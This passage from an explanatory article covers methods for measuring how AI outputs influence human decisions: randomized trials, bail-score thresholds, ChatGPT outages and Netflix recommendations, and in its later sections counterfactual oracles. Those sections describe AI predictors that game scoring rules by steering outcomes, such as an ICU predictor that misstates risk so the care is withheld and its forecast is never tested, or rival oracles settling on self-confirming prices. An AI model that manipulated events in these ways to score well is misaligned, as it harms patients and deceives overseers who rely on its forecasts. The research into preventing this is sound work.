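Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates that a study is too small to tell apart "regions of indistinguishability". Suppose a bank can make only 175 random predictions per group, and the default rate is 30% with one prediction. A rate of 35% with the other prediction then lies inside the region, and a rate of 40% lies on its edge. The formula gives only 50% power at the edge, so a bank that wants to be reasonably sure of detecting an effect should treat the region as wider.

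This affects how to read a null (non-significant) result. Suppose 53 of 175 borrowers default in one group and 58 of 175 in the other. The difference is about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7 points lower to 13 points higher. The prediction probably does not change the default rate by 20 points, but a change of 10 points is still possible.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model where effects are subtle, random predictions are costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effects. That seems too strict as a general rule, because some effects that are too small to detect are also too small to matter. It would be better to decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out effects that large.

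### A test on real records

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made for studying outcome performativity, so they used the Open Bandit Dataset from the online fashion store ZOZOTOWN. For some visits, the store had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the center or on the right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl dropped the items in the center, then treated left or right placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Placement had a significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

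The effect in the men's data was tiny, and clicks were rare. When Gower-Winter and Krempl repeatedly drew random samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. They used the women's data to check for false alarms, but this assumes that placement had no effect there, and a null result cannot establish that. Concluding that men and women respond differently would require comparing the two effects directly, not just their p-values.

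The placement of a jacket on a web page is also not a prediction about the customer. The case study shows that the test can work on real random assignments, but it does not show that a prediction changed the outcome it predicted.

### From outcomes to decisions

The test measures outcomes, and a prediction can affect an outcome without changing anyone's decision. For example, a student may give up after hearing that a computer predicted he would fail, or a bank's software may set an interest rate directly from the prediction, with no human involved.

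A researcher has to rule out these other routes before concluding that the prediction had its effect through a human decision. Only the advisor should see the prediction, and no software should act on it. Even then, the advisor might influence the student without making a decision that she would record. For example, she might be less encouraging to a student she expects to fail, and psychologists have found that people often perform better when others expect more of them (the Pygmalion effect). The researcher should therefore record the advisor's decision in every case and check whether the random prediction changed it.

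To test only whether the output influenced the decision, the researcher can put the decision in the table instead of the later outcome. The same test and formula apply, and the study can often be much smaller. Suppose a random warning raises the share of students who get extra help from 20% to 40%, and help raises a student's chance of graduating from 60% to 80%. The warning then raises the graduation rate only from 64% to 68%. The formula gives about 40 students per group for the effect on help and about 1,080 for the effect on graduation, and both numbers roughly double for 80% power. A study could easily miss the effect on graduation even though the warnings had changed many of the advisors' decisions.

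### Rearranging search results

Search engines offer a case where the outcome is itself a human decision, namely which result to click. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to measure how far a company can change people's behavior by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be what person u does now and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the company took action f. Performative power is

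P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different the two behaviors are, E averages over chance, and "sup" means the largest value that the company can reach or approach with any of its available actions.

Since a distance is never negative, changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If an action makes ten people in 100 click a link they would have skipped and ten others skip a link they would have clicked, the average number of clicks stays the same, but performative power is at least 0.2. An experiment can usually measure only the change in the average, so it gives a minimum for performative power. Testing a single action also gives only a minimum, because another action might have a larger effect.

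In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied this to web search. Their interest came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring Google's own shopping service in its search results. They could not change Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen.

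Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and randomly chose an arrangement. It might leave the page alone, swap two of the top three ordinary results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. If a participant repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement so the change would not be obvious. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited. The 85 participants used the extension in their everyday browsing between September 2023 and January 2024, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyzed 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google. They left out each person's first four days, when participants might have been most aware of taking part.

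On Google, the result that would normally come first got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a drop of about 44%. When moved down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than other results did, so participants were also responding to the results themselves.

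The largest loss was 66%, between a page with no advertisements or shopping boxes and a page that has them and also moves the first result to second place. This figure applies only to searches where Google normally displays a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data.

This is strong evidence that the order of results changes which ones people click, but it doesn't show why. People may trust the search engine's judgment, or they may click the first acceptable result without thinking about the ranking. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages might differ for other users. Hardt and colleagues had proposed estimating such effects without an experiment, using the positions in which platforms already display content.

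### When random outputs are unacceptable

Random predictions are easy to justify when the worst result is that a shopper sees a less relevant product. But no hospital should tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are beyond saving, and no court should give a judge random risk scores. A false output, unlike a hidden one, can lead the decision-maker to a worse decision than she would have made alone.

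Random outputs can also distort the behavior the researcher wants to measure. A judge who knows the scores are random has no reason to follow them. If the researcher doesn't tell her, he is deceiving her about a decision she is responsible for, and she may notice that the scores make no sense and stop trusting them. Either way, her response may be poor evidence of how she would treat a system that usually gives sensible advice.

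A milder approach is to vary the output only in ways that keep it accurate or at least defensible. The search experiment reordered and hid real results but didn't invent any. Small changes also help prevent spillover, since people who keep getting bad results may change how they search. The European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because the altered results were too poor. In a test run of the browser extension, feedback gave no sign that users noticed the changes.

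A researcher can also vary the wording. "This defendant has a 70% chance of returning to court" and "This defendant has a 30% chance of missing court" give the judge the same information, so a difference in her decisions would show that the wording influenced her, but not how much the information did. A language model's output may be a whole conversation, which has much more wording to vary and makes it harder to change one thing at a time.

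Another option is to vary the threshold at which a system changes its recommendation. In Dane County, the tool's usual cutoff for recommending cash bail was a score above 4. The court could have tossed a coin in each case to decide whether to keep that cutoff or raise it by one point. The recommendations would have differed only for people whose higher score was 5 and who had no violence flag. The scores on the printout would have remained accurate, but the comparison would have measured only the influence of the recommendation, not of the scores.

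A court could also randomize only near-ties, where the system's estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold and there is little reason to prefer either recommendation. This does the least harm, but few cases qualify. If one case in ten is a near-tie, a court that needs 356 in each group would have to hear about 7,100 cases. The result would also apply only to near-ties, where the judge is probably less sure of her own view and may follow a recommendation more readily than in a clear case.

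## Using variation already in the records

Many AI systems were in use before anyone thought of testing their influence, and researchers who come later may not be able to hide or alter the outputs. Sometimes the law prevents this. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computed risk level when setting bail, so courts there could not have run a trial that hid it from judges in half of cases. Even where a trial is possible, it can take years, while the records of past decisions already exist.

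Records also cover ordinary decisions by people who didn't know anyone would study them, often far more decisions than a trial could include. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 bail decisions from across Kentucky, about 70 times as many as in the first year's data from the Dane County trial.

Nobody randomized the AI system's outputs in these cases, so the researcher has to find a reason the outputs varied that had nothing to do with the cases themselves.

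### Why more records may not help

Suppose a court's software gives each defendant a score equal to twice his number of prior arrests. The records show that each extra arrest raises the chance of detention by 10 percentage points. The judge may be reacting only to the arrests, or she may be reacting only to the score, with each point of the score raising the chance of detention by 5 percentage points.

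Let x be the number of arrests and ŷ the score, and suppose the chance of detention rises by αx + βŷ. Since ŷ = 2x, this equals (α + 2β)x. We can learn from the records that α + 2β = 10, but α = 10 with β = 0 and α = 0 with β = 5 fit them equally well. More cases would not help, because every case with three arrests would still have a score of six.

The bank that predicts defaults has the same problem, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it arises with any fixed formula unless the researcher adds assumptions. In a simulation with 200,000 cases, they ignored the problem and trained a model on both the facts and the predictions. The model attributed the whole outcome to the predictions, and it forecast the results of a new prediction system less accurately than a model trained on the facts alone.

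They describe three conditions under which the effect can be recovered. One is randomness in the output, which can exist without an experiment. Some systems add noise to protect privacy, so identical cases get slightly different outputs, and in the simulations even a little noise was enough. Randomness can also come from the inputs. Two equally able students may get different predictions because one had a bad day when he took the SAT, but a researcher who uses this has to know how noisy the test is. A software update might also work, since the old and new versions can give different outputs for the same facts, but only if nothing else changes at the same time.

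Another condition is that the system's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the facts. If the score were x² + 2x, the chance of detention would rise by (α + 2β)x + βx², and the curve in the records would reveal β. This works only if the judge's own reaction to arrests is linear, which is a weak basis for conclusions from court records. If each additional arrest makes her stricter by more than the last, her own reaction accounts for part of the curve, and the records can't show how much.

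The remaining condition is that the output jumps while the facts change smoothly, as when a system recommends detention for scores above a cutoff. If decisions also jump at the cutoff, the output is probably the cause. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this jump reveals the output's effect in every case if the effects of the facts and the output add together. Otherwise, it reveals the effect only near the cutoff.

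All of this requires someone to have stored the outputs, which organizations often fail to do.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

Hardt and colleagues cite an early example of the threshold design from search advertising, a 2015 study in which Narayanan and Kalyanam estimated how an advertisement's position affects clicks. Moving from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a gain of about 21% over the second position's 0.0233. This estimate would be too high if the companies that narrowly won the top position also wrote better advertisements.

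Albright used a risk-score threshold to study judges' bail decisions. Pretrial officers in Kentucky gave each defendant points, mostly for criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. An officer then phoned a judge, who could be told the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes. A 2011 law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

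After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points received a recommendation for release, but those with 14 points did not. Albright estimated that falling just below the cutoff raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Of defendants with exactly 14 points, 16% were released without money bail.

At 14 points, the label also changed from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumped from about 40% to about 60%. Both changes were already there before the law, when there was no recommendation, and the gap in release rates at the cutoff was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the gap after the law leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

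Even this may be an overstatement, because judges did not have to hear the risk level before the law took effect. To find out how often they had used it, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (label changes) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
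| Moderate to high (label changes, and after the law the recommendation too) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the lower cutoff, the gap before the law was about 80% of the gap after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label at the upper cutoff, and F the effect of the felony convictions. The gap at the upper cutoff was 0.8L + F, or 6.5 points, before the law and R + L + F after it, so the increase of 6.2 points equals R + 0.2L. If the convictions had no effect, L is 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, and R is about 4.6. If the label had no effect, R is 6.2. Dividing these values of R by the base of 16% gives roughly the 30–40% increase in release without money bail that Albright attributes to the recommendation in cases near the cutoff.

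This is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but the size of the effect is less certain. The records cover less than three months before the law, so the gaps measured for that period are imprecise. A previous draft of Albright (2024) put the effect near the cutoff at 50%.

Threshold designs also fail if people can move cases across the cutoff. The Kentucky checklist included whether the defendant had a verified local address, so an officer who wanted someone released might have tried harder to verify it. Researchers therefore check whether unusually many cases fall just below the cutoff.

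Some algorithms give hardly any cases a score near the threshold. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a decision tree that sorts defendants into three groups and assigns everyone in a group the same score. With only three possible scores, defendants on opposite sides of the threshold may be very different from each other.

### Before and after a system arrives

Comparing decisions before and after a system is introduced is more convincing if the change did not apply to some cases. High-risk defendants in Kentucky got no recommendation before or after the law, so the change in their release rate suggests how the rate for other defendants might have changed without the law. If the release rate rises by 17 percentage points in the group that gets recommendations and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences,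 assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Albright's estimate was 15 percentage points, on a base of 31%. It covers the whole range of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, not just those near the cutoff. But the law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes, such as requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That changed who came before the judges, so Albright dropped those offenses from the data.

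The release rate also rose by about 15 points among people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. The judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so they probably learned nothing new from the recommendation. Albright suggests that they followed it because a judge who does so gets less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Or judges may have been deferring to the legislature, which had written the recommendation into law. If so, the same advice from a software company might have had less effect.

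The decisions changed much more than the jail population did. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) reports that the Kentucky reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Decisions can change without much effect on incarceration because some defendants who must pay bail do pay it and go home.

When a system starts everywhere on the same day, there may be no comparison group. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a sudden switch to risk scores. They found more release without payment and less detention after the switch. The date is the cutoff, so the design fails if anything else that affects judges' decisions changed at about the same time.

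A launch is less useful if people adopt the tool gradually. The Decoder reports that researchers studying skills and jobs warned against treating the launch of ChatGPT as a "clean natural experiment."

Organizations often introduce a system in one office after another, and the offices still waiting can serve as the comparison group. This works badly if the office most eager for the system goes first, because its decisions may have been changing anyway. Using an office that already has the system as the comparison can also mislead if the system's effect grows over time. Suppose two offices each approve 50% of applications, and the system raises approvals by 4 points at first and by 10 points after six months. Office A gets the system in January and office B in July. In July, approvals rise from 50% to 54% in office B and from 54% to 60% in office A. A researcher who uses A as the comparison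 group will find that approvals rose 2 points less in B than in A, and wrongly conclude that the system reduced approvals. Comparing B only with offices that don't have the system yet avoids this error.

Effects can also fade. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), summarizing the Virginia research, notes that judges used the risk scores less over time, so a study of the first few months would have overestimated the scores' effect in later years.

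The researcher also has to measure the decisions themselves, because workers could be making many decisions differently without any change in their pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used difference-in-differences to study chatbots in Danish workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours, but they found that employers had reorganized tasks around the chatbots.

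### Outages and bans

An outage removes an AI system's output without anyone choosing which cases lose it. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether the system affects investors. According to Singapore Management University, where the research began, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

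If only some investors used ChatGPT, they must have cut their trading by more than 6%. If they normally made a fifth of all trades, for instance, the cut would have been 30%. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) also quotes a finding that the drop was larger for companies with news just before or during an outage. This supports the explanation, since investors have more reason to consult a chatbot when there is news to interpret.

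Millions of trades took place during these outages, but there were only eight of them, so a randomization test should compare the outages with random sets of eight ordinary periods at the same times of day. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses a longer list of 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

Outages are not entirely random either. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major AI apps had 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and links the rise to heavier workloads. That gives researchers more outages to study, but if services fail when demand is high, they may fail on days when people face unusual decisions. If an outage fell on a busy trading day, the extra trading would hide part of the drop the outage caused. A fault at a shared internet provider would exaggerate the drop, because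 investors would lose other tools along with ChatGPT.

A drop in trading also doesn't show that the investors would have decided differently. Some may have waited until ChatGPT came back. People who are used to a tool may do worse without it than people who never had it, so an outage is an imperfect substitute for a world where the tool never existed.

A ban lasts longer than an outage, so people are less able to wait it out. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). The ban's negative effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports showed more signs of AI use.

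The ban had a different effect on programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that losing ChatGPT made no significant difference overall to the amount or quality of Italian developers' work. Less experienced developers did better without it, so the overall figure may combine gains for some developers with losses for others. Some users may also have got around the block, and if so, both studies understate the effect of losing access.

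### Adjusting for recorded differences

Often there is no cutoff, rollout or outage, and people see the output in some cases only because they chose to look at it. Suppose a doctor consults a system in 80 of 100 hard cases and 20 of 100 easy ones. She orders a scan in 60% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, whether or not she consults it. She will then order scans in 52% of the cases where she consulted the system and 28% of the others, a gap of 24 points, even though the system had no effect on her decisions.

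If the records show which cases were hard, the researcher can compare cases of similar difficulty, and the gap disappears. If they contain many facts about each case, she can use a statistical model to make the same kind of comparison.

Ben-Michael and colleagues give two assumptions needed to estimate an output's effect from existing records. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among cases with the same recorded facts, whether the decision-maker saw the output is unrelated to what she would have decided with or without it. The second, overlap, is that each kind of case includes some with the output and some without it. If a doctor always consults the system in hard cases, the records cannot show what she would have done in a hard case without it.

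A researcher can check for overlap but not for unconfoundedness, because the confounding would come from factors nobody recorded. For example, the doctor may consult the system when something about the patient worries her. *Beyond Code* points out that people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't in skill, motivation or the demands of their projects. The researcher can only test how sensitive the result is to such differences, as Imai and colleagues did in Dane County.

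Relying on variation already in the records is usually the weakest of the designs for studying human decisions. It is more credible when the researcher has all the information that determined who saw which outputs.

### Checking the method against an experiment

Netflix has that information because its own software decides what to recommend. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first released in November 2025, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the viewer's existing tastes. They used 35 days of records from about 2 million American users, with a catalog of roughly 7,000 titles.

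Their model gives each title a value for each user, based on what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if the title appears in a prominent place on the home page. The higher the total, the more likely the user is to watch the title. To estimate the bonus, they adjusted for the information available to the recommendation system and treated the remaining variation in what users saw as random. Much of that variation was random because the system deliberately tries out some recommendations to learn from the results.

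Zielnicki and colleagues then compared targeted users who saw a recommendation with average users who did not. The targeted users were much more likely to watch the title, but 51.3% of the difference came from their existing tastes rather than from the recommendation. Another 6.8% was the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 41.9% came from its larger effect on the users Netflix had targeted.

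That last figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that a title gets the same bonus for every user. A bonus that triples the odds of watching would raise one user's chance from 1% to about 3% and another's from 10% to 25%. The second user responds more only because she was already more interested. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not allow some users to be more responsive to recommendations than others.

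They checked the model against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about 1 million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films, in place of randomly chosen other titles. For each title, they measured its diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = viewing the title gained / viewing lost by the titles shown less.

If the titles shown less often lost 1,000 viewings and one film gained 120, that film's ratio would be 0.12. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to a control group whose recommendations they had not changed, and used it to predict the ratios in the experiment. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86.

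This shows that the model was good at predicting what people would watch instead, but it does not test how strongly recommendations influence them. If every effect were half as large, the titles shown less would lose 500 viewings and the film would gain 60, but the ratio would still be 0.12. Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated the bonuses directly from some of the experimental data. The results were similar to those from ordinary variation, which is some evidence that the estimated size of the effect is right.

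The experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so it provides less evidence about drastic changes. The model predicts that completely random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true loss would probably be larger because users would come to trust the recommendations less, which the model doesn't account for.

### Where no experiment is possible

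The Netflix result shows that ordinary records can sometimes give much the same answer as an experiment. The match supports the assumption that the leftover variation in Netflix's recommendations was effectively random, but that assumption could easily be false elsewhere, such as in a court or a hospital. Netflix's system varies its recommendations on purpose, and Netflix has the information behind them. A court's risk score usually follows a fixed formula, and the judge hears things that never reach the records.

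If one hospital can run a trial of an alert, researchers can apply their statistical adjustments to that hospital's ordinary records and check whether they get the same result as the trial. If the results match, researchers have some reason to trust the same adjustments at a similar hospital that can't run a trial, provided its doctors choose when to consult the alert in much the same way.

Without a trial, a researcher can still check the adjusted records by looking for effects that the system's output could not have had. Suppose a doctor records a diagnosis before she can open the output. If the adjusted records seem to show that the output changed that diagnosis, the adjustment has failed. Finding no such effect is encouraging, but the doctor might still have opened the output because of something she noticed after recording the diagnosis.

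## Predicting what would have happened had nobody read the output

Researchers can estimate what people would have decided without an output by looking at other cases, either in trials or in records. They can also ask a prediction system directly. Suppose an AI system forecasts how likely a committee is to approve a proposal. If the system can also forecast how likely approval would be if the committee read no forecast, the difference between the two figures is a prediction of the first forecast's influence on the vote.

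It is hard to train a system to predict what would happen if nobody read its predictions. Designers usually train a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and if people read those forecasts, the forecasts may have affected what happened.

### Self-confirming predictions

A prediction is self-confirming if it is accurate once people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

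f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This equals p when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper could publish any of the three and be right. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would get the same average score under the usual measures of accuracy, although a run is nine times as likely after the second. The probability of a run if the newspaper had published nothing may differ from all three.

*Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has already written a check for £1 million. He asks the recipient to predict the gift, then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, whatever he had planned to give. The post acknowledges that real donors are rarely so sensitive to predictions, and presents predictions that suggest a new course of action as the bigger problem. If the owner of a profitable company reads a forecast of zero profit, she may conclude that a disaster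 is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true.

Rewarding accuracy does not reliably produce self-confirming predictions either. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost never self-confirming. A slightly inaccurate prediction can score better if it makes the outcome more certain.

### The counterfactual oracle

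AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that is rewarded only for predictions nobody has read. The system first records its prediction, and then a random draw decides whether to erase it, usually with a small probability of erasure. If the prediction is erased, nobody reads it, but an automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the prediction and the system gets no reward.

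Let ŷ be the prediction and Y the outcome, and let I be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(Y, ŷ),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when ŷ equals the expected value of Y. One example is −(Y − ŷ)². Since only erasures count, the best prediction is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

For this to work, the prediction must have no effect after an erasure. If h is everything that happened before the prediction and e is the erasure, the condition is

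P(Y | h, e, ŷ) = P(Y | h, e, ŷ′)

for every outcome and every pair of predictions ŷ and ŷ′. A forecast of zero profit might lead the owner to close her company, but only if she reads it, and then it earns nothing. After an erasure the company carries on, and the forecast scores badly. The design therefore removes the incentive to make self-confirming predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this in a simulation with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before investors read it, the company earned a fixed profit. If investors read the prediction, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the right prediction for an erasure is 6, but if investors read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would be self-confirming, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training,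 the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when investors read them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a prediction no longer applies once someone reads it. He proposes that the system report a range instead. For a simple question, the range runs from the value with no information to the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. Here it would be 6 to 10.5. Heitzig is right that 6 is a poor guide to what the company will earn. But a researcher measuring influence needs a figure for the world where nobody read the prediction, because the influence is the gap between 6 and 7.8.

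### Influence as the difference between two predictions

In 2019, Armstrong suggested using the system itself to estimate this gap, by comparing the prediction it makes when it assumes its output will be erased unread with the one it makes without that assumption. He proposed the difference as a measure of how manipulative a prediction might be. A forecast that simply gave people useful information would also produce a gap, so a large gap shows influence but not necessarily manipulation.

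Suppose the system predicts a 0.70 probability that the committee will approve a proposal if it reads the forecast, and 0.55 if it does not. The forecast's predicted influence is the difference, 15 percentage points.

If the committee reads the 0.70, that figure has to be self-confirming to be accurate, and the original problem returns. It is simpler to show the committee only the 0.55 and seal the 0.70 until after the vote. The 0.70 is then the predicted chance of approval after the committee reads "0.55". Perhaps it is higher because wavering members learn that approval is more likely than not. A separate system should make the sealed prediction, because if one system were rewarded for both, training could favor showing the committee whatever figure made its vote easiest to predict.

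Checking both predictions takes a series of votes. Suppose the committee considers 600 proposals, and a random draw erases the forecast for half of them. The predicted probability of approval averages 0.70 when the committee reads the forecast and 0.55 when it does not. If the predictions are right, the committee should approve about 210 of the 300 proposals with a forecast and about 165 of the 300 without one. Each count would usually fall within about 17 of its expected value. If the committee approves 204 and 171, both counts fit the predictions, and the measured influence is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 19.

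The 11-point figure comes from randomizing by case, so it would be valid even if the predictions were worthless. The predictions add a separate figure for each proposal, which the researcher can check by sorting the proposals by predicted influence. If the predicted influence is 25 points for half of them and 5 points for the rest, the measured gap should be much larger in the first half. If it isn't, the figures for individual proposals could be useless even though their average is right.

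Without such a series, the 15 points are a forecast of the influence, not a measurement. Small errors in the two predictions can produce a large error in the difference between them. If the true probabilities were 0.65 and 0.60, each prediction would be off by only 5 points, but the predicted influence would be 15 points when the true influence was 5.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared language models that simulate people's answers in social science experiments. Models that imitated the answers about equally well differed greatly in how accurately they predicted the experiments' effects. Choosing instructions that produced more realistic answers made the predicted effects less accurate.

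Some forecasts of effects may still be useful. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested language models on 3,068 effects from 39 papers, using results released after the models' training data ended. More capable models seemed to do better, though there were fewer results to test them on. A good record on economics experiments would be some reason to take a system's forecast of an effect seriously, but only weak evidence that it can forecast its own effect on a particular committee.

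Newer designs for safe predictors still use predictions of what would happen if nobody read the answer, but they don't rely on random erasures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a system for the probability of an event assuming its output has no influence, for instance because it is deleted immediately. The paper warns that any answer could appear valid if this scenario contradicts the system's training data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. This also removes the incentive to steer events, but it provides no erased cases for checking the 0.55.

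### Leaks and other forecasters

An erasure is useless if people get the answer some other way. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on oracle designs, point out that users want all their questions answered, so users would probably reword an erased question and ask it again. Related questions can leak the answer too. A committee that cannot see the forecast of its vote on a bridge might instead ask when construction will begin.

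Armstrong and O'Rourke ruled out putting the same question to another oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. If people would read the second answer, the first oracle does best by predicting what happens after they read it, rather than what would happen if they read neither. Under a stricter rule, one random draw would decide whether to withhold all the answers to a group of related questions until the outcome is known. Users would get fewer answers, and someone would still have to recognize which questions are related.

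A company cannot apply such a rule to a competitor's system. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle to predict semiconductor prices. When either company erases its prediction, people still read the other's. Each oracle therefore predicts what will happen when people read the other's prediction, and the two can settle on a self-confirming price. The companies could avoid this by using the same random draw to decide when to erase both predictions, but they would have to cooperate.

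This is a serious problem for a design meant to prevent manipulation, but less so for measuring influence, because a competitor's forecast can count as part of the ordinary circumstances. Erasing one forecast while the committee still reads another measures what the first adds to the second. That addition may be zero even if either forecast alone would raise the chance of approval by 15 percentage points, so a researcher who wants to measure their joint influence has to erase both.

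### When people notice that an answer is missing

A committee used to forecasts may react to a blank page by postponing the vote or hiring a consultant. A reader made this point in a comment on *Predicting perverse donors*, noting that the method needs people who "won't act too strangely" when no answer arrives.

The prediction of 0.55 could be exactly right for a committee that expected a forecast and did not get one, while a committee that had never used the system would approve with probability 0.60. The forecast's influence would then be 15 points compared with the first committee and 10 points compared with the second. Random erasures, like random hiding, can check only the first comparison.

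Frequent erasures might help by making missing forecasts routine. People can also commit in advance to what they will do without a forecast. In *Contest*, a 2019 call for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong gives the example of funders who want to know which research team to support. They commit to funding two randomly chosen teams after an erasure and comparing them after a year. This makes it clear what the oracle is predicting, though the funders would hardly have chosen teams at random if they had never consulted it. A more natural commitment for the committee would be to vote on the scheduled day with its usual papers.

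### How often to erase

The counterfactual oracle learns only from erasures, so it learns slowly if they are rare. At an erasure rate of 1%, the committee's 600 proposals would supply six training examples. Rubi and Johannes warn that this kind of training can be expensive and slow.

Rare erasures also weaken the check on the predictions. At a 10% erasure rate, 60 of the 600 forecasts would go unread, and the confidence interval for the measured influence would extend about 13 points in each direction. An influence of 15 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. At that rate, the committee would need almost 1,800 proposals to match the precision of an even split.

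Designers could train the system on old records first and then use the erasures to correct it. They should not rely on the old records alone, because circumstances change. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano recommends choosing training cases at random from the system's current cases, after it has answered them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the training cases should resemble the rest. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* likewise explains erasure as a random choice of the cases the system learns from.

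More erasures would speed up learning but deprive people of more forecasts. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) studies this trade-off for risk scores in use. If a score leads doctors to treat high-risk patients, those patients do better, and a model updated on their records will underestimate the risk. Withholding the score for some patients avoids this bias. That group must be large enough to keep the updated score accurate for everyone, but no larger than necessary, because its members lose the benefit of the score.

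### Setting predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the incentive to steer decisions without erasing anything. Hudson illustrates this incentive with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the system predicts 90% for one of them, the patient gets the extra care and the prediction is 70 points too high. The system scores best by predicting exactly 70%, because the patient then doesn't get the extra care and the prediction is only 20 points too low.

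The hospital could ask for two predictions, one for each treatment. But a single system could still score well by falsely predicting that the extra care would raise the risk of death above 90%. The doctors would then withhold the care, and nobody would test the prediction. The system would score better because the outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk than at 20%.

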